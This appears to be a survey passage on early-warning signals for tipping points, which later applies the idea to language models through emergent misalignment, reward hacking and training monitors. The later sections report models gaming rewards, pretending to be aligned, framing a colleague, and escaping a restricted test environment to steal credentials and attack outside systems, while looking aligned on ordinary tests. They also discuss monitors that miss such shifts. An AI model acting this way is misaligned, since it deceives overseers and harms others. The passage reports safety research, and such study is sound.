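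Other researchers have designed indicators for rate-induced tipping. In *Koopman early warning signals for bifurcation and rate-induced tipping*, Nathaniel, Roesch and colleagues (2026) include the control parameter in a predictive model of the system's motion and track the model's prediction error. This error should grow when the system stops following its stable state. In a simplified model of the Atlantic circulation, variance rose whether or not the system later tipped, while the new indicator better separated the cases that tipped from those that didn't. But the indicator rose abruptly near the threshold, which limits the lead time, and the error can also grow when the predictive model fails to capture other motion.

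### Measuring the wrong variable

A system usually weakens in one direction first, and a measurement that barely registers movement in that direction will miss the slowing. Suppose a system has two independent parts, u and v, with equal noise. The recovery rate of u falls from 1 to 0.1, which raises its variance tenfold, while the recovery rate of v stays at 1. If a sensor records v plus a tenth of u, the variance of its signal rises by only 9%, and few records are long enough to show a change that small.

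Lohmann and Gottwald (2025), in *Choosing observables that capture critical slowing down before tipping points*, show that the choice of variable also affects an extrapolated tipping date. They simulated a system with two variables, x and y, approaching a fold. The sum x + y gave an accurate date once the system was fairly close to the threshold. Early data on y alone gave a date that was far too late, and the difference x − y gave no usable date.

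The problem is worse in large systems. Lohmann and Gottwald also studied a global ocean model with almost a million variables, in which the Atlantic circulation collapses when enough fresh water enters the North Atlantic. Earlier work had found that only a very small share of the variables fluctuated significantly more before the collapse. The best single indicator was the salinity of the deep North Atlantic, whose variance grew twelvefold.

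A diffusion map looks for the combination of variables that relaxes most slowly, which avoids searching every variable for a suitable measurement. Close to the collapse, it identified a pattern of cold, fresh water in the deep Atlantic. The variance of this pattern grew 21-fold, much more than that of any single variable.

However, the slowest pattern in a system is not always the one losing stability. At lower levels of fresh water, the method picked out slow changes in other oceans. The pattern losing stability became the slowest only at the last setting tested, about 1% below the collapse. Each simulation lasted 33,000 years, far longer than any instrumental record of the Atlantic. Lohmann and Gottwald warn that unless researchers already know from the physics what to measure, a reliable warning may be possible only very near the threshold.

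### Warnings without a threshold

The previous examples concern missed warnings, but *Ambiguity of early warning signals for climate tipping points* (Rietkerk, Skiba and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on false ones. Changes in the noise can cause them, and so can a single large event. In a climate simulation that included the 1257 eruption of Samalas in Indonesia, autocorrelation rose significantly over 20% of the Earth's surface and variance over 24%. If every place varied independently, chance would produce significant rises over only about 5%.

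Places close together share the same weather, so chance trends tend to cover large areas. When Rietkerk and colleagues allowed for this, about 30% of the surface would have had to show a trend for the overall result to be significant. A map with many apparent warnings can therefore be weaker evidence than it looks.

Changes in measurement can also create trends. Rietkerk and colleagues generated random records with no loss of stability and altered how an observer would have recorded them:

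- When the number of measurements grew over time and interpolation filled the gaps, variance rose and autocorrelation fell.
- When the record was an average of a growing number of series, autocorrelation rose and variance fell.
- When the instrument registered only values above a fixed level, and the underlying average rose past that level, both variance and autocorrelation rose.

Ditlevsen and Johnsen's rule that both indicators must rise would reject the first two records but accept the third. The third resembles ice cores that record summer melting, such as those from central-western Greenland, because these cores contain no signal until the temperature reaches the melting point.

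Researchers can guard against such errors by estimating noise and recovery separately, as Morr and colleagues did, or by giving their surrogate records the same gaps and instrument changes as the real data. These corrections work only for problems the researchers have anticipated.

The hardest false alarms to remove are those in which the slowing is real. Consider

dx/dt = μ − 0.1x − x³

This system has one stable state for every value of μ. As μ falls from 1.1 to 0, the state moves smoothly from x = 1 to x = 0, and the recovery rate, 0.1 + 3x², falls from 3.1 to 0.1. This 31-fold decline is larger than the twentyfold decline in the harvested population's recovery rate just before the population collapsed. If μ keeps falling, the recovery rate rises again. The state never jumps, and returning μ to its old value restores the old state.

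Rietkerk and colleagues found the same ambiguity in a simple model of the Atlantic circulation. Added fresh water led to a tipping point when the feedback between salinity and flow was strong, and to a smooth, reversible decline when it was weak. Variance, autocorrelation and an estimate of the recovery rate gave significant warnings in both cases.

Researchers who use these signals to measure resilience would not count the smooth case as an error. Disturbances in the example above last 31 times as long, which could matter a great deal to someone managing a fishery or a forest. The slowing is a false alarm only if someone presents it as a forecast of collapse.

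### Selection and base rates

Many tests of early-warning signals start with a known collapse and look for signals in the data before it. *Probability of noise- and rate-induced tipping* (2016) cautions that selecting records in which the system tipped invites statistical mistakes. It cites simulations by Boettiger and Hastings in which systems that jumped purely by chance gave more false positives.

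A system has to move far from its resting state before it can jump by chance. Records that stop just before such jumps are therefore more likely to contain large, long-lasting excursions, which raise variance and autocorrelation. A researcher who collects only these records could report a high success rate even though none of the systems was losing stability. To avoid this, researchers can include similar systems that did not change, as O'Brien and colleagues did with lakes.

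Selection also encourages people to confuse the chance of a warning when a threshold is near with the chance that a threshold is near when there is a warning. The first can be much higher than the second. Rietkerk and colleagues compare the problem to a car alarm. A burglary will probably set off the alarm, but when an alarm sounds, a passing lorry or a clap of thunder is a more likely cause.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 systems are near a threshold, and an indicator detects 80% of them but gives a false alarm for 10% of the other 950. It correctly flags 40 systems and wrongly flags 95, so only 40 of the 135 alarms, or about 30%, are true. That share depends heavily on how many systems are near a threshold and on the rate of false alarms.

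| Systems near a threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 10% | 7% |
| 5% | 80% | 10% | 30% |
| 20% | 80% | 10% | 67% |
| 5% | 80% | 2% | 68% |

An alarm that is correct only 30% of the time can still be worth acting on, because it raises the probability of a nearby threshold from 5% to 30%, while the absence of an alarm lowers it to about 1%. If responding takes little effort, as it did when Pace's team stopped adding nutrients to a lake, a 30% probability may be more than enough reason to act. A second alarm from an equally accurate indicator would raise the probability to 77% if the two indicators' errors were independent. The errors of variance and autocorrelation calculated from the same record are not independent, because the same unusual fluctuations affect both.

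The calculation can be written in terms of odds:

odds after the warning = odds before × (probability of the warning if a threshold is near ÷ probability of the warning if not)

In the main example, the odds are 1 to 19 before the warning and the ratio is 8, which gives odds of 8 to 19 afterwards.

Rietkerk and colleagues recommend this approach and show that a statistically significant trend can even be evidence against a threshold. In their illustration, an indicator rises with a Kendall's τ of 0.3, which would be significant compared with an unchanging system. But in their simple Atlantic model, a τ of exactly 0.3 is about five times as likely when the system declines smoothly as when it approaches a tipping point. If experts had put the chance of an approaching tipping point at one in three, this result would lower it to 8.7%. The researchers chose these numbers as an illustration, not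 as estimates for the real Atlantic. In practice, both the starting odds and the likelihood ratio may be hard to estimate, but stating them at least lets other people challenge them.

### When to expect a warning

The table lists the conditions under which slowing is likely to give a useful warning.

| Condition | How to check | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| The resting state loses stability gradually at a bifurcation | Use a physical model or experiments on similar systems | A jump without slowing, or slowing without a jump |
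| Conditions change much more slowly than the system recovers | Compare the two time scales; a ratio well below 0.1 is desirable | The system tips before the signal is clear |
| Random pushes are small compared with the barrier to another state | Estimate the noise strength and look for earlier jumps | A chance jump long before the bifurcation |
| The measured variable responds to the weakening direction | Identify that direction with a model, or disturb the system and see what responds | The slowing does not show up in the data |
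| The record is long and the sampling frequent enough | Calculate the expected sampling error before looking for a trend | Chance variation hides or imitates a trend |
| Noise and measurement methods stay the same, or their changes are known | Keep separate records of disturbances and instruments | A false trend, or a real one that cancels out |
| The false-alarm rate and the base rate are roughly known | Test the method on similar systems that did not change | Nobody can say how likely an alarm is to be true |
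| The warning comes early enough to act on | Compare the expected lead time with the time needed to respond | A correct warning that is of no use |

A well-run flight test meets most of these conditions, although in explosive flutter the damping may fall too late to give a useful warning. The Atlantic circulation fails, or may fail, several of them, including those on the speed of change, the choice of variable and the consistency of the measurements.

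Someone who only wants to track resilience does not need a bifurcation or a base rate. They still need the right variable, an adequate record and consistent measurements, because without these even the claim that a system has become slower to recover may be wrong.

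## What approaching a threshold would mean for an AI system's dispositions

Flutter engineers know which vibration to measure, which speed to vary and how to shake the wing, but researchers who study a language model have to work out the equivalents. A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and on the text it has received so far. A disposition could approach a threshold during training, as the weights change, or during a conversation, when only the text changes. Recovery means something different in each case.

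### Translating the terms

| Term | Training | Conversation | Model scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| State variable | Rate of a behaviour, or an internal activation, in successive saved versions of a model | The same measures, turn by turn | The same measures in separate finished models |
| Control parameter | Share of harmful training data, for example | Share of the text that pushes towards harmful answers | Number of weights |
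| Disturbance | A short burst of different data | An unusual message | A separate test on each model |
| Recovery | Behaviour returns as the original training resumes | Behaviour returns over the next few turns | Researchers can compare recovery between models, but cannot watch it slow down in one |

As a state variable, the rate of a behaviour, such as the share of answers that are harmful, gives little information while the behaviour is rare, even though the rate is what people care about. Its variance is also misleading. If every answer is either harmful or harmless, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the harmful share, so it grows about ninefold as p rises from 1% to 10%, whether or not the model has become less stable.

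Activations are the numbers a network computes as it processes text. Researchers can measure them even when every answer is harmless, but they need to know which combination of activations, called a direction, to track. A direction that works in one model may not work in another. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) compares two copies of a model, one trained on insecure code and the other on bad medical advice. Removing the insecure-code copy's harmful direction from the medical-advice copy made the medical-advice copy's answers more harmful.

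Training steps look like a control parameter because researchers plot results against them, but a step is really a unit of time. In a typical experiment, researchers switch from ordinary data to harmful data all at once. The conditions jump at the first step and then stay the same while the model moves towards a new resting state. That movement can look abrupt. Suppose training reinforces a behaviour in proportion to how often it already appears:

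dp/dt = sp(1 − p)

If s is 0.1 per step and the behaviour starts in one answer in a million, p takes 138 steps to reach 50%, but only 44 steps to go from 10% to 90%. An observer would see a long flat stretch followed by a steep rise, although the system crossed no threshold during that time. The bifurcation in this equation is at s = 0, where the harmless state becomes unstable, and switching the data moved s past 0 in a single step. The equivalent of a flight test would be to raise the share of harmful data in small increments and train at each one until the behaviour settled.

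Recovery also depends on training continuing. When training stops, the weights stay fixed, so a finished model has no tendency to undo a change in them. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained a model with rewards for cheating and, partway through, added an instruction never to cheat. Cheating fell briefly and then rose again, which resembles recovery. But the instruction stayed in place, so the model was adapting to new conditions rather than recovering from a brief disturbance.

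In a conversation, each reply becomes part of the text that shapes the next one, so random token choices disturb the system much as gusts disturb a wing. When researchers test a saved version of a model, the same randomness only adds measurement error, because the test answers do not change the weights.

Model scale is different again because nobody slowly enlarges one model and measures how it recovers from disturbances along the way. Dai and colleagues also kept each yeast population at one setting, but their populations were otherwise alike, while models of different sizes often differ in their data and design too.

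### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned (trained further) OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026, *Conditional misalignment*). This is emergent misalignment, broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on narrowly harmful examples. The best-known results come from eight questions that the researchers selected after seeing the answers. The misalignment rate was 20% on those questions but 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*).

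Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models. For each model, they compared how a version trained on insecure code and a version trained on secure code completed 240 neutral sentences. GPT-4o became misaligned, but only two of the open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, did so in both training runs.

In one DeepSeek run, the two versions were about equally aligned until step 8 of 40, when the insecure version's score began to fall sharply. By then it had learned 93% of the coding task. In Qwen3-235B, the last version with no significant misalignment came at step 24 in one run and step 12 in the other. These figures show when the difference became detectable, and it may have begun earlier.

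Turner and colleagues (2025) looked for a transition in the weights. They froze the original model and trained only a rank-1 adapter, a small addition to the weights built from two vectors. According to *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), they found the adapter learned the harmful direction over a narrow window of training steps, in models of several families and sizes.

One sign of such a transition is a turn in the path that the adapter's vectors follow during training. Researchers measure it by calculating the cosine of the angle between two displacements, from a vector's position at one step to its positions five steps earlier and five steps later. A straight path gives −1 and a complete reversal gives 1. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) applied this measure to Qwen2.5-14B during training on risky financial advice. It found a spike around step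 200, but the spike did not coincide with a rise in misaligned answers, and later rounds of training produced many peaks. The comparison is imperfect because the misalignment scores cited come from a run with a larger adapter. Still, a turn in the weights shows only that the model has started learning something different, which can happen without a bifurcation.

The timing also depends heavily on the training data. Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment*, tested Qwen2.5-7B every two training steps, using another model to score the malice of its answers from 0 to 100. With harmful medical data, malice appeared at steps 14 to 16, and the score reached 31 or 47 by step 20, depending on how harmful the data were. With incorrect maths, malice appeared only at steps 160 to 186, and the score stayed below 1.

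A change that looks sudden when plotted against training steps can look gradual on another axis. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) plotted misalignment against training loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts its training examples. In most cases misalignment rose logarithmically as the loss fell, with some fluctuations. If the loss drops quickly early in training, misalignment can also rise quickly, even if misalignment itself has no threshold.

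Dubiński and colleagues came closer to varying a true control parameter. They trained separate copies of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversation, then asked the eight questions with and without an instruction to format the answer as Python code.

| Share of insecure code | Instruction to format as code | GPT-4o misaligned answers | GPT-4.1 misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
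| Up to 90% | No | Below 0.4% | Below 2.1% |
| 20% | Yes | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | Yes | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Insecure code alone produces broad misalignment, so the answers without the instruction suggest a jump somewhere between 90% and 100%. With the instruction, much of the rise had already happened by 20%, so the apparent threshold depends on the prompt. The overall rate with the instruction rose steadily, but on some questions misalignment appeared abruptly or peaked at an intermediate share. Averaging over questions can hide such jumps if they happen at different shares.

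The share of harmful data is also an incomplete control parameter. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that training on one 5% subset of a harmful dataset gave a misalignment rate of 20%, while another subset of the same size gave up to 60%. Airspeed is also incomplete as a control parameter for flutter, because flutter depends on the aircraft's load too, but engineers know what that load is.

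The evidence for a threshold in model size is weaker still. Schreiber and Goldstein found a correlation of 0.67 between size and misalignment after training on insecure code, with consistent misalignment only in models above 200 billion weights. But only four of the 13 models were about that size or larger, and two of those were versions of DeepSeek-V3.1. After training on reckless medical advice, all 12 models they tested became misaligned, including small ones. So any size threshold would have to depend on the training data.

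### Learning to exploit rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a high reward. Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the task, for example by ending a program before its tests can run. In a November 2025 study from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained a model on documents that described such tricks, then on coding tasks that were vulnerable to these tricks and came from Anthropic's production systems. Yudelson and Ivanov summarise the result as strong, consistent misalignment in every evaluation, including sabotage, cooperation with malicious users and pretending to be aligned.

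Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the effect in Llama-3.3-70B. They trained the model for 24 steps on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests and gave it hints about how to cheat. By the end, models that learned to cheat did so almost every time. Their misalignment scores, averaged over ten measures, ranged from 0.25 to 0.36 across runs. One measure was how often the model tried to frame a colleague for a financial violation. Misalignment rose as models learned to cheat, but not in runs where the model never learned to.

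When the training prompt described cheating as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat but was about as aligned as models that had not learned to cheat. How often a model cheats therefore does not by itself determine how misaligned it is.

The simultaneous rise would be expected if misalignment followed cheating smoothly and cheating spread like the behaviour in the earlier equation. Training can reinforce a trick only after the model has tried it, which would explain a slow start followed by a rapid rise. Plotting misalignment against the rate of cheating for each run would show whether misalignment also has a threshold. An average over runs is less informative, because abrupt changes at different steps combine into a gradual curve.

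Other models have learned to cheat without becoming broadly misaligned. Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b on a varied set of exploitable tasks without first giving them documents about reward hacking. Both models cheated often, and some of the cheating carried over to new tasks, but their scores on the Anthropic study's misalignment tests stayed near zero. In its reproduction, the UK AI Security Institute found that cheating was consistent but misalignment was not. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that documents about reward hacking may lead a model to treat cheating as part of a malicious character, but acknowledge that their training may have been too weak.

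The choice of test also mattered in a later Anthropic experiment. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model on 80 exploitable production environments. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the trained model broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. Before this training, the model never carried out unauthorised attacks. Yet the trained model appeared aligned in tests that offered no clear reward for misbehaving. Researchers tracking only those tests during training would have seen no change, whether or not the model crossed a threshold.

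### A formula for when a response tips

*Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (Johnson and Huo, 2026) proposes a formula for how many good outputs a model produces before the first bad one. It applies within a response or conversation, while the weights stay fixed. The formula represents each piece of text as a vector. B is the average vector for a set of good phrases, and D is the average for a set of bad ones. The vectors P₁, P₂ and so on represent the conversation so far. A dot product, such as B·D, is larger when two vectors are longer or point in more similar directions.

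The derivation simplifies the model to a single attention head, the component that decides how much each earlier piece of text influences the next one:

1. The head compares the latest piece of text with every piece so far, including itself. It gives each a weight proportional to e raised to the power of their dot product divided by T, a constant that sets how selective the head is.
2. It averages all the vectors using these weights. The result is the context vector, c.
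3. The next output is good if c·B is larger than c·D, and bad if c·D is larger.

After n good outputs, the latest piece of text is B, and c is proportional to

Σ Pᵢe^(Pᵢ·B/T) + nBe^(B·B/T)

Setting c·B equal to c·D and solving for n gives the tipping point:

n* = Σ (Pᵢ·B − Pᵢ·D)e^(Pᵢ·B/T) / [(B·D − B·B)e^(B·B/T)]

The result is rounded up to a whole number. The numerator measures how strongly the conversation so far favours good output, and the denominator measures how strongly each new good output pulls the model towards a bad one. Good outputs can have this effect when D is a long vector that points in nearly the same direction as B. If B·D is smaller than B·B, good outputs reinforce themselves and can continue indefinitely.

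Johnson and Huo illustrate the formula with B = (0.8, 0), D = (0.9, 0.5) and a conversation A, C, C, A, where A = (0.4, −0.3). If C is (0.2, 0.2), which favours D, and T is 1, n* is 0.14, so the model gives one good output before tipping. If C is (−0.2, −0.2), n* is 3.3 and the model gives four. In the second case, c·D − c·B is −0.056 after the first good output, −0.025 after the second, −0.005 after the third and 0.008 after the fourth. This difference changes gradually, but the output switches as soon as it becomes positive, because the model always chooses the larger of the two scores.

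This switch is not a bifurcation, because no resting state loses stability when the difference crosses zero. The formula does contain a change in stability, at B·D = B·B. If training made B·D − B·B ten times smaller and changed nothing else, the model in the second case would give 34 good outputs instead of four, and at zero it would never tip. But training controls B·D − B·B, so a longer conversation does not bring the model closer to that threshold.

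Johnson and Huo tested the formula on six small models with 124 million to 410 million weights, including GPT-2. It correctly predicted whether tipping would be immediate or delayed in 16 of 18 cases, and in 15 of 16 when they excluded two cases close to the boundary. Always predicting immediate tipping would have been right in 13 of the 18. The formula's two failures both involved negation, as in "The Earth is not flat", where the words resemble the bad phrases but the sentence is true.

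An advantage of three cases is small, especially because the cases share models and prompts and so are not independent. Most of the tipping happened immediately, so the test provides little evidence about whether the formula can give the length of a long run of good outputs. The bad category also included off-topic and garbled sentences, which small models often produce, so a shift into bad outputs is not necessarily a change in disposition.

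Huo and Johnson (2026), in *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs*, extended the theory to many layers of attention. They correctly classified tipping as immediate or delayed in 19 of 21 cases, using seven models with up to 12 billion weights. The evidence for larger commercial models is indirect. Huo and Johnson cite a study in which 53% of ChatGPT's responses to high-risk prompts contained harmful content, but they couldn't test the formula on ChatGPT because they had no access to the necessary vectors.

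### Telling a bifurcation from a steep curve

Scoring answers against a cutoff can make a gradual change look abrupt. Rao and colleagues, following Turner and colleagues, counted an answer as misaligned if another model gave it an alignment score below 30 out of 100 and judged it coherent. Suppose the alignment scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15. As the average falls in equal steps from 80 to 60 to 40, the share below 30 rises from 0.04% to 2.3% to 25%.

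This cannot be the whole explanation for emergent misalignment, because Park and colleagues used a continuous score and malice still rose within a few steps. But the rise could still follow a smooth, steep curve. The table shows how further measurements could distinguish the possibilities, using a fold as the example of a bifurcation.

| Measurement | Fold bifurcation | Smooth, steep curve | Scoring effect |
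|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous scores at closely spaced settings | A gap remains | Intermediate values fill the gap | The change becomes gradual |
| Many runs at one setting near the change | Two clusters are possible | One cluster | One cluster in the continuous score |
| Control parameter raised slowly, then lowered | The change reverses at a different setting | It reverses at the same setting | It reverses at the same setting |
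| Recovery from small disturbances | Slows towards zero | May slow, but not to zero | No necessary change |

The third test is easy to get wrong. Rao and colleagues trained a model on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad again. At first, just 40 good examples seemed to restore its alignment, and further bad advice had little effect. This looked like hysteresis, but the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the second round of bad advice made the model misaligned again. They also switched completely between datasets, whereas a test for hysteresis would change the mixture slowly enough for the model to settle after each change.

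Apparent recovery can also be misleading. Dubiński and colleagues trained misaligned models on up to 10,000 harmless examples. The models could then pass the standard questions but still give misaligned answers when a prompt resembled the coding tasks from their earlier training, so a test without such prompts would have missed the remaining misalignment.

The most thorough attempt to distinguish a transition from a steep curve concerns grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and much later, often suddenly, learns the general rule. In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on addition that wraps round like the hours on a clock. On a 53-hour clock, for example, 50 + 10 = 7. They used the fraction of all possible sums included in training as the control parameter, and measured each network's state at the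 end of training so as not to confuse that parameter with time.

Physicists distinguish a true transition from a smooth crossover by studying systems of different sizes. A true transition gets sharper as the system grows, while a crossover keeps a finite width. Bi and colleagues kept the network the same and enlarged the task by using clocks with larger prime numbers of hours. Their first experiment covered 13 primes from 53 to 251 and ten training fractions, with 50 runs of each combination, or 6,500 runs in all. A second used six primes up to 397 and more closely spaced fractions.

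As their measure m of a network's internal organisation, they took the logarithm of the variation in its activations along the five strongest directions divided by the variation along all the others. It rises when a few patterns dominate. They then calculated

U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩/(3⟨m²⟩²)

where the angle brackets mean an average over runs. Near a true transition, the curves of U for different sizes should cross at about the same value of the control parameter. They crossed at a training fraction of about 0.39 in the first experiment and 0.42 in the second.

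The other test used the variance of m between runs, which peaks near the transition. In a smooth crossover, the peak should level off as the task grows. A curve that keeps rising fitted the peaks much better than one that levels off. The Akaike information criterion, which compares how well equations fit, differed by 11.4 in the first experiment and 16.8 in the second. Bi and colleagues conclude that the change behaves like a transition, but they could not determine its type. One statistic gave weak evidence of a first-order transition, like freezing, but the runs formed a single cluster instead of the two expected from such a transition.

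This result is limited because the largest prime was only about seven times the smallest, so the peak could still level off in larger tasks. Bi and colleagues also compared their curve with only one alternative curve that levels off. It is unclear what should count as size for dispositions. Bi and colleagues argue against using the number of weights, because changing it also changes the kind of model.

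Researchers could still borrow much of the design by training one model on closely spaced mixtures of harmful and harmless data, with many runs per mixture, and measuring its activations as well as its answers. Existing studies have too few runs to show reliably whether the results form one cluster or two. Dubiński and colleagues trained three to six copies at each mixture, and Schreiber and Goldstein trained each open model twice on insecure code.

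## Precursor measurements tried on AI systems

Researchers have looked for advance signs of trouble in AI systems during training, during conversations and while a model writes a single response. A measurement gives early warning only if it changes before the behaviour does. Many instead detect a change that has already happened, sometimes one that ordinary tests are too coarse to show, which is useful but too late to prevent it.

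A trained classifier learns to recognise trouble from labelled examples of past failures, whereas a generic signal such as critical slowing down comes from a theory of how systems lose stability. The generic signal can therefore, in principle, work for a failure that nobody has seen before.

### Training runs that break down

In a loss explosion, a model's training loss suddenly shoots up after falling for hours or days, which can ruin the run. Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Alignment as Predictor of Loss Explosion in Neural Network Training*, propose a warning sign based on how this happens. Each layer of a network multiplies its input vector by a matrix of weights, which stretches one direction more than any other. Spectral alignment is the cosine of the angle between an input and that direction. In a healthy layer, inputs point both ways along the direction, so the cosines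 average about zero. If nearly all inputs point the same way, each training step increases the stretching, activations grow and the loss eventually explodes.

Qiu and colleagues reproduced two such failures and compared each with a stable run, in which the average stayed near zero.

| Model | Cause of the failure | Average alignment reaches about −0.2 | Loss explodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Low-precision arithmetic | Step 6,671 | About step 11,000 |
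| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Learning rate five times that of the stable run | Step 76 | About step 647 |

These are long lead times, but two failures are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate. Qiu and colleagues also knew which layer to examine because they had already traced the instability to it. In the GPT-2 run, the largest stretching factor of the weights was visibly abnormal by about step 8,000, so spectral alignment gave warning roughly 1,300 steps earlier than this cruder measure. Its main advantage is that it is easier to interpret, since a stretching factor of 7.5 was harmless in one experiment, while a factor of about 2.5 preceded failure in the other.

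Spectral alignment depends on knowing the mechanism of the failure. It warns of failed training but doesn't reveal a model's dispositions, since a model can learn harmful behaviour while its loss falls smoothly.

### A bifurcation in a network's representations

Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, applies bifurcation theory to the way a network organises its activations. While the network trains, Yang fits a set of round clusters to its activations without influencing the training. All the clusters have the same precision β, which is 1 divided by their variance, and their centres start together at the average of the data. They stay together until β exceeds

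β_c = 1/λ_max

where λ_max is the variance of the activations along their most variable direction. If that variance is 4, β_c is 0.25, and clusters with a β of 0.2 stay merged. If training spreads the activations until the variance is 6, β_c falls to 0.17. The ratio β/β_c has then risen from 0.8 to 1.2, and the centres move apart. This is a pitchfork bifurcation, at which a symmetric state loses stability and new stable states branch off on either side of it.

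The bifurcation happens in the fitted clusters. It means that the activations have spread out enough to form groups, but the network's behaviour need not be near a threshold. Yang tested the ratio in experiments on grokking, the delayed learning of a general rule. When the task was addition on a 97-hour clock, the ratio passed 1 at about step 37, and accuracy on unseen sums jumped at about step 8,900. The ratio also passed 1 at about step 36 in three control runs without weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. None of those runs learned the general rule within 50,000 steps.

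The crossing cannot show whether a network will generalise, or when. The delay before generalisation was about 147,000 steps with weak weight decay and about 1,250 with more training examples. Yang can forecast the delay from the weight decay, but the formula comes from runs on the same task that had already generalised.

The ratio also changed before other measures when Yang disrupted the training of an image network. In one run, Yang removed a step that sharpens the network's training targets. The ratio diverged from a healthy run's at epoch 2 (an epoch is one pass through the data), and the accuracy of the network's image clusters diverged at epoch 10. By epoch 50, accuracy was about 25%, compared with 55% in the healthy run. In another run, smaller batches of images also shifted the ratio at epoch 2, but accuracy ended higher than in the healthy run, at about 70%. Yang also switched a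 healthy network to smaller batches partway through training. Within 25 batches, its ratio was clearly different from the undisturbed network's, while the difference in training loss was still within the noise.

In these tests, Yang introduced a disruption, and the ratio detected it before its effect on accuracy was visible. The ratio did not show whether the effect would be good or bad. Yang ran each condition only once and chose the alarm levels afterwards, so the lead times are provisional.

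Other researchers have reported rising variability at transitions in learning. *Emergent Slow Thinking in LLMs as Inverse Tree Freezing* (2025) reports that the variance of accuracy on individual problems peaks as a model learns to solve them. Right-or-wrong answers vary most when half are right, so the variance peaks at the midpoint of any rise in accuracy from zero to 100%, however gradual.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) describes a model that learns to write one character at a time. The model made more errors during the phase transition than in the 100 epochs before it, and its production of correct words became less regular. The paper suggests using such measures as early-warning indicators, but the irregularity appeared during the transition.

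### Fine-tuning on harmful data

In an exploratory experiment on emergent misalignment, a researcher trained two small Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion weights, on mixtures of good and bad medical advice. The researcher compared each model's activations with those of a model trained only on good advice. With 5% bad advice, the activations had moved 28% as far as they did with 100%, and with 10% they had moved 45% as far. Other models judged the answers to open-ended questions and found a meaningful amount of misalignment only at 100%. An AI agent then searched for more revealing questions, which lowered the detection threshold to 50%.

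The activations were a more sensitive detector than the answers, but the experiment did not test early warning. Each mixture produced a separate finished model, and the researcher measured its activations and answers at the same stage. The gap between 5% and 50% would become a lead time only if someone raised the share of bad advice gradually. The gap also depends on the questions, which Dubiński and colleagues showed by requesting answers formatted as code.

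Activations can also drift with little or no misalignment. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) trained models on dangerous advice about extreme sports and on harmless answers to the same prompts. In Llama and Qwen models, training on the harmless answers caused 72% and 65% as much drift as training on the dangerous ones. Yet across all four models, at most 0.46% of answers were misaligned after harmless training, compared with 7% to 26% after dangerous training.

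Nghiem and colleagues therefore track the direction of the drift as well as its size. They first find a direction in the model's activations for each of seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. To do this, they give the model instructions that express the trait and instructions that contradict it, then take the difference between the two sets of average activations. During fine-tuning, they run 115 neutral prompts through the model every ten steps and measure how far its average activations have moved along each direction. A classifier trained on earlier fine-tuning runs uses these seven measurements to predict the rate of misaligned answers, and raises an alarm if the predicted rate exceeds 6%.

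The classifier was trained on runs with four datasets and tested on 36 runs with three others. The test runs produced 468 saved versions. A version counted as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned, and 217 did. The table compares the classifier with monitors that used other information.

| Information used by the monitor | Dangerous versions missed | Safe versions flagged |
|---|---|---|
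| Movement along seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Movement along a persona vector for "evil" | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Total size of the activation drift | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait. Runjin Chen and colleagues used such vectors in 2025 to monitor and predict changes in a model's character during fine-tuning. In Nghiem and colleagues' test, the vector flagged nearly all the dangerous versions, but also a quarter of the safe ones. These figures do not show whether the signal changed before the behaviour did.

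The seven-trait monitor's timing was less impressive than its accuracy. Of the 24 runs that became dangerous, it raised an alarm before the answers crossed the 6% line in four, at the same saved version in 16, and afterwards in four, so the median lead was zero. Nghiem and colleagues therefore recommend using it to decide when to run behavioural tests, which take more resources. All five of the safe versions it flagged came from runs that later became dangerous, so the accuracy figures count some early alarms as mistakes.

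Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, measure something closer to the variance used in ecology. They asked models to play 100 different characters and rate 30 statements about morality from 0 to 5, ten times each. They calculated two quantities:

- Susceptibility measures how much the average ratings differ between characters.
- Robustness is 1 divided by the typical spread of repeated ratings by the same character.

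After four models were trained on insecure code, their susceptibility rose by an average of 70% and their robustness fell by 75%, which corresponds to roughly four times as much spread. GPT-4o gave the most extreme ratings, 0 or 5, in 73% of its answers, up from 19%. Part of the drop in robustness came from fine-tuning itself, since training on secure code also reduced it, by 60%.

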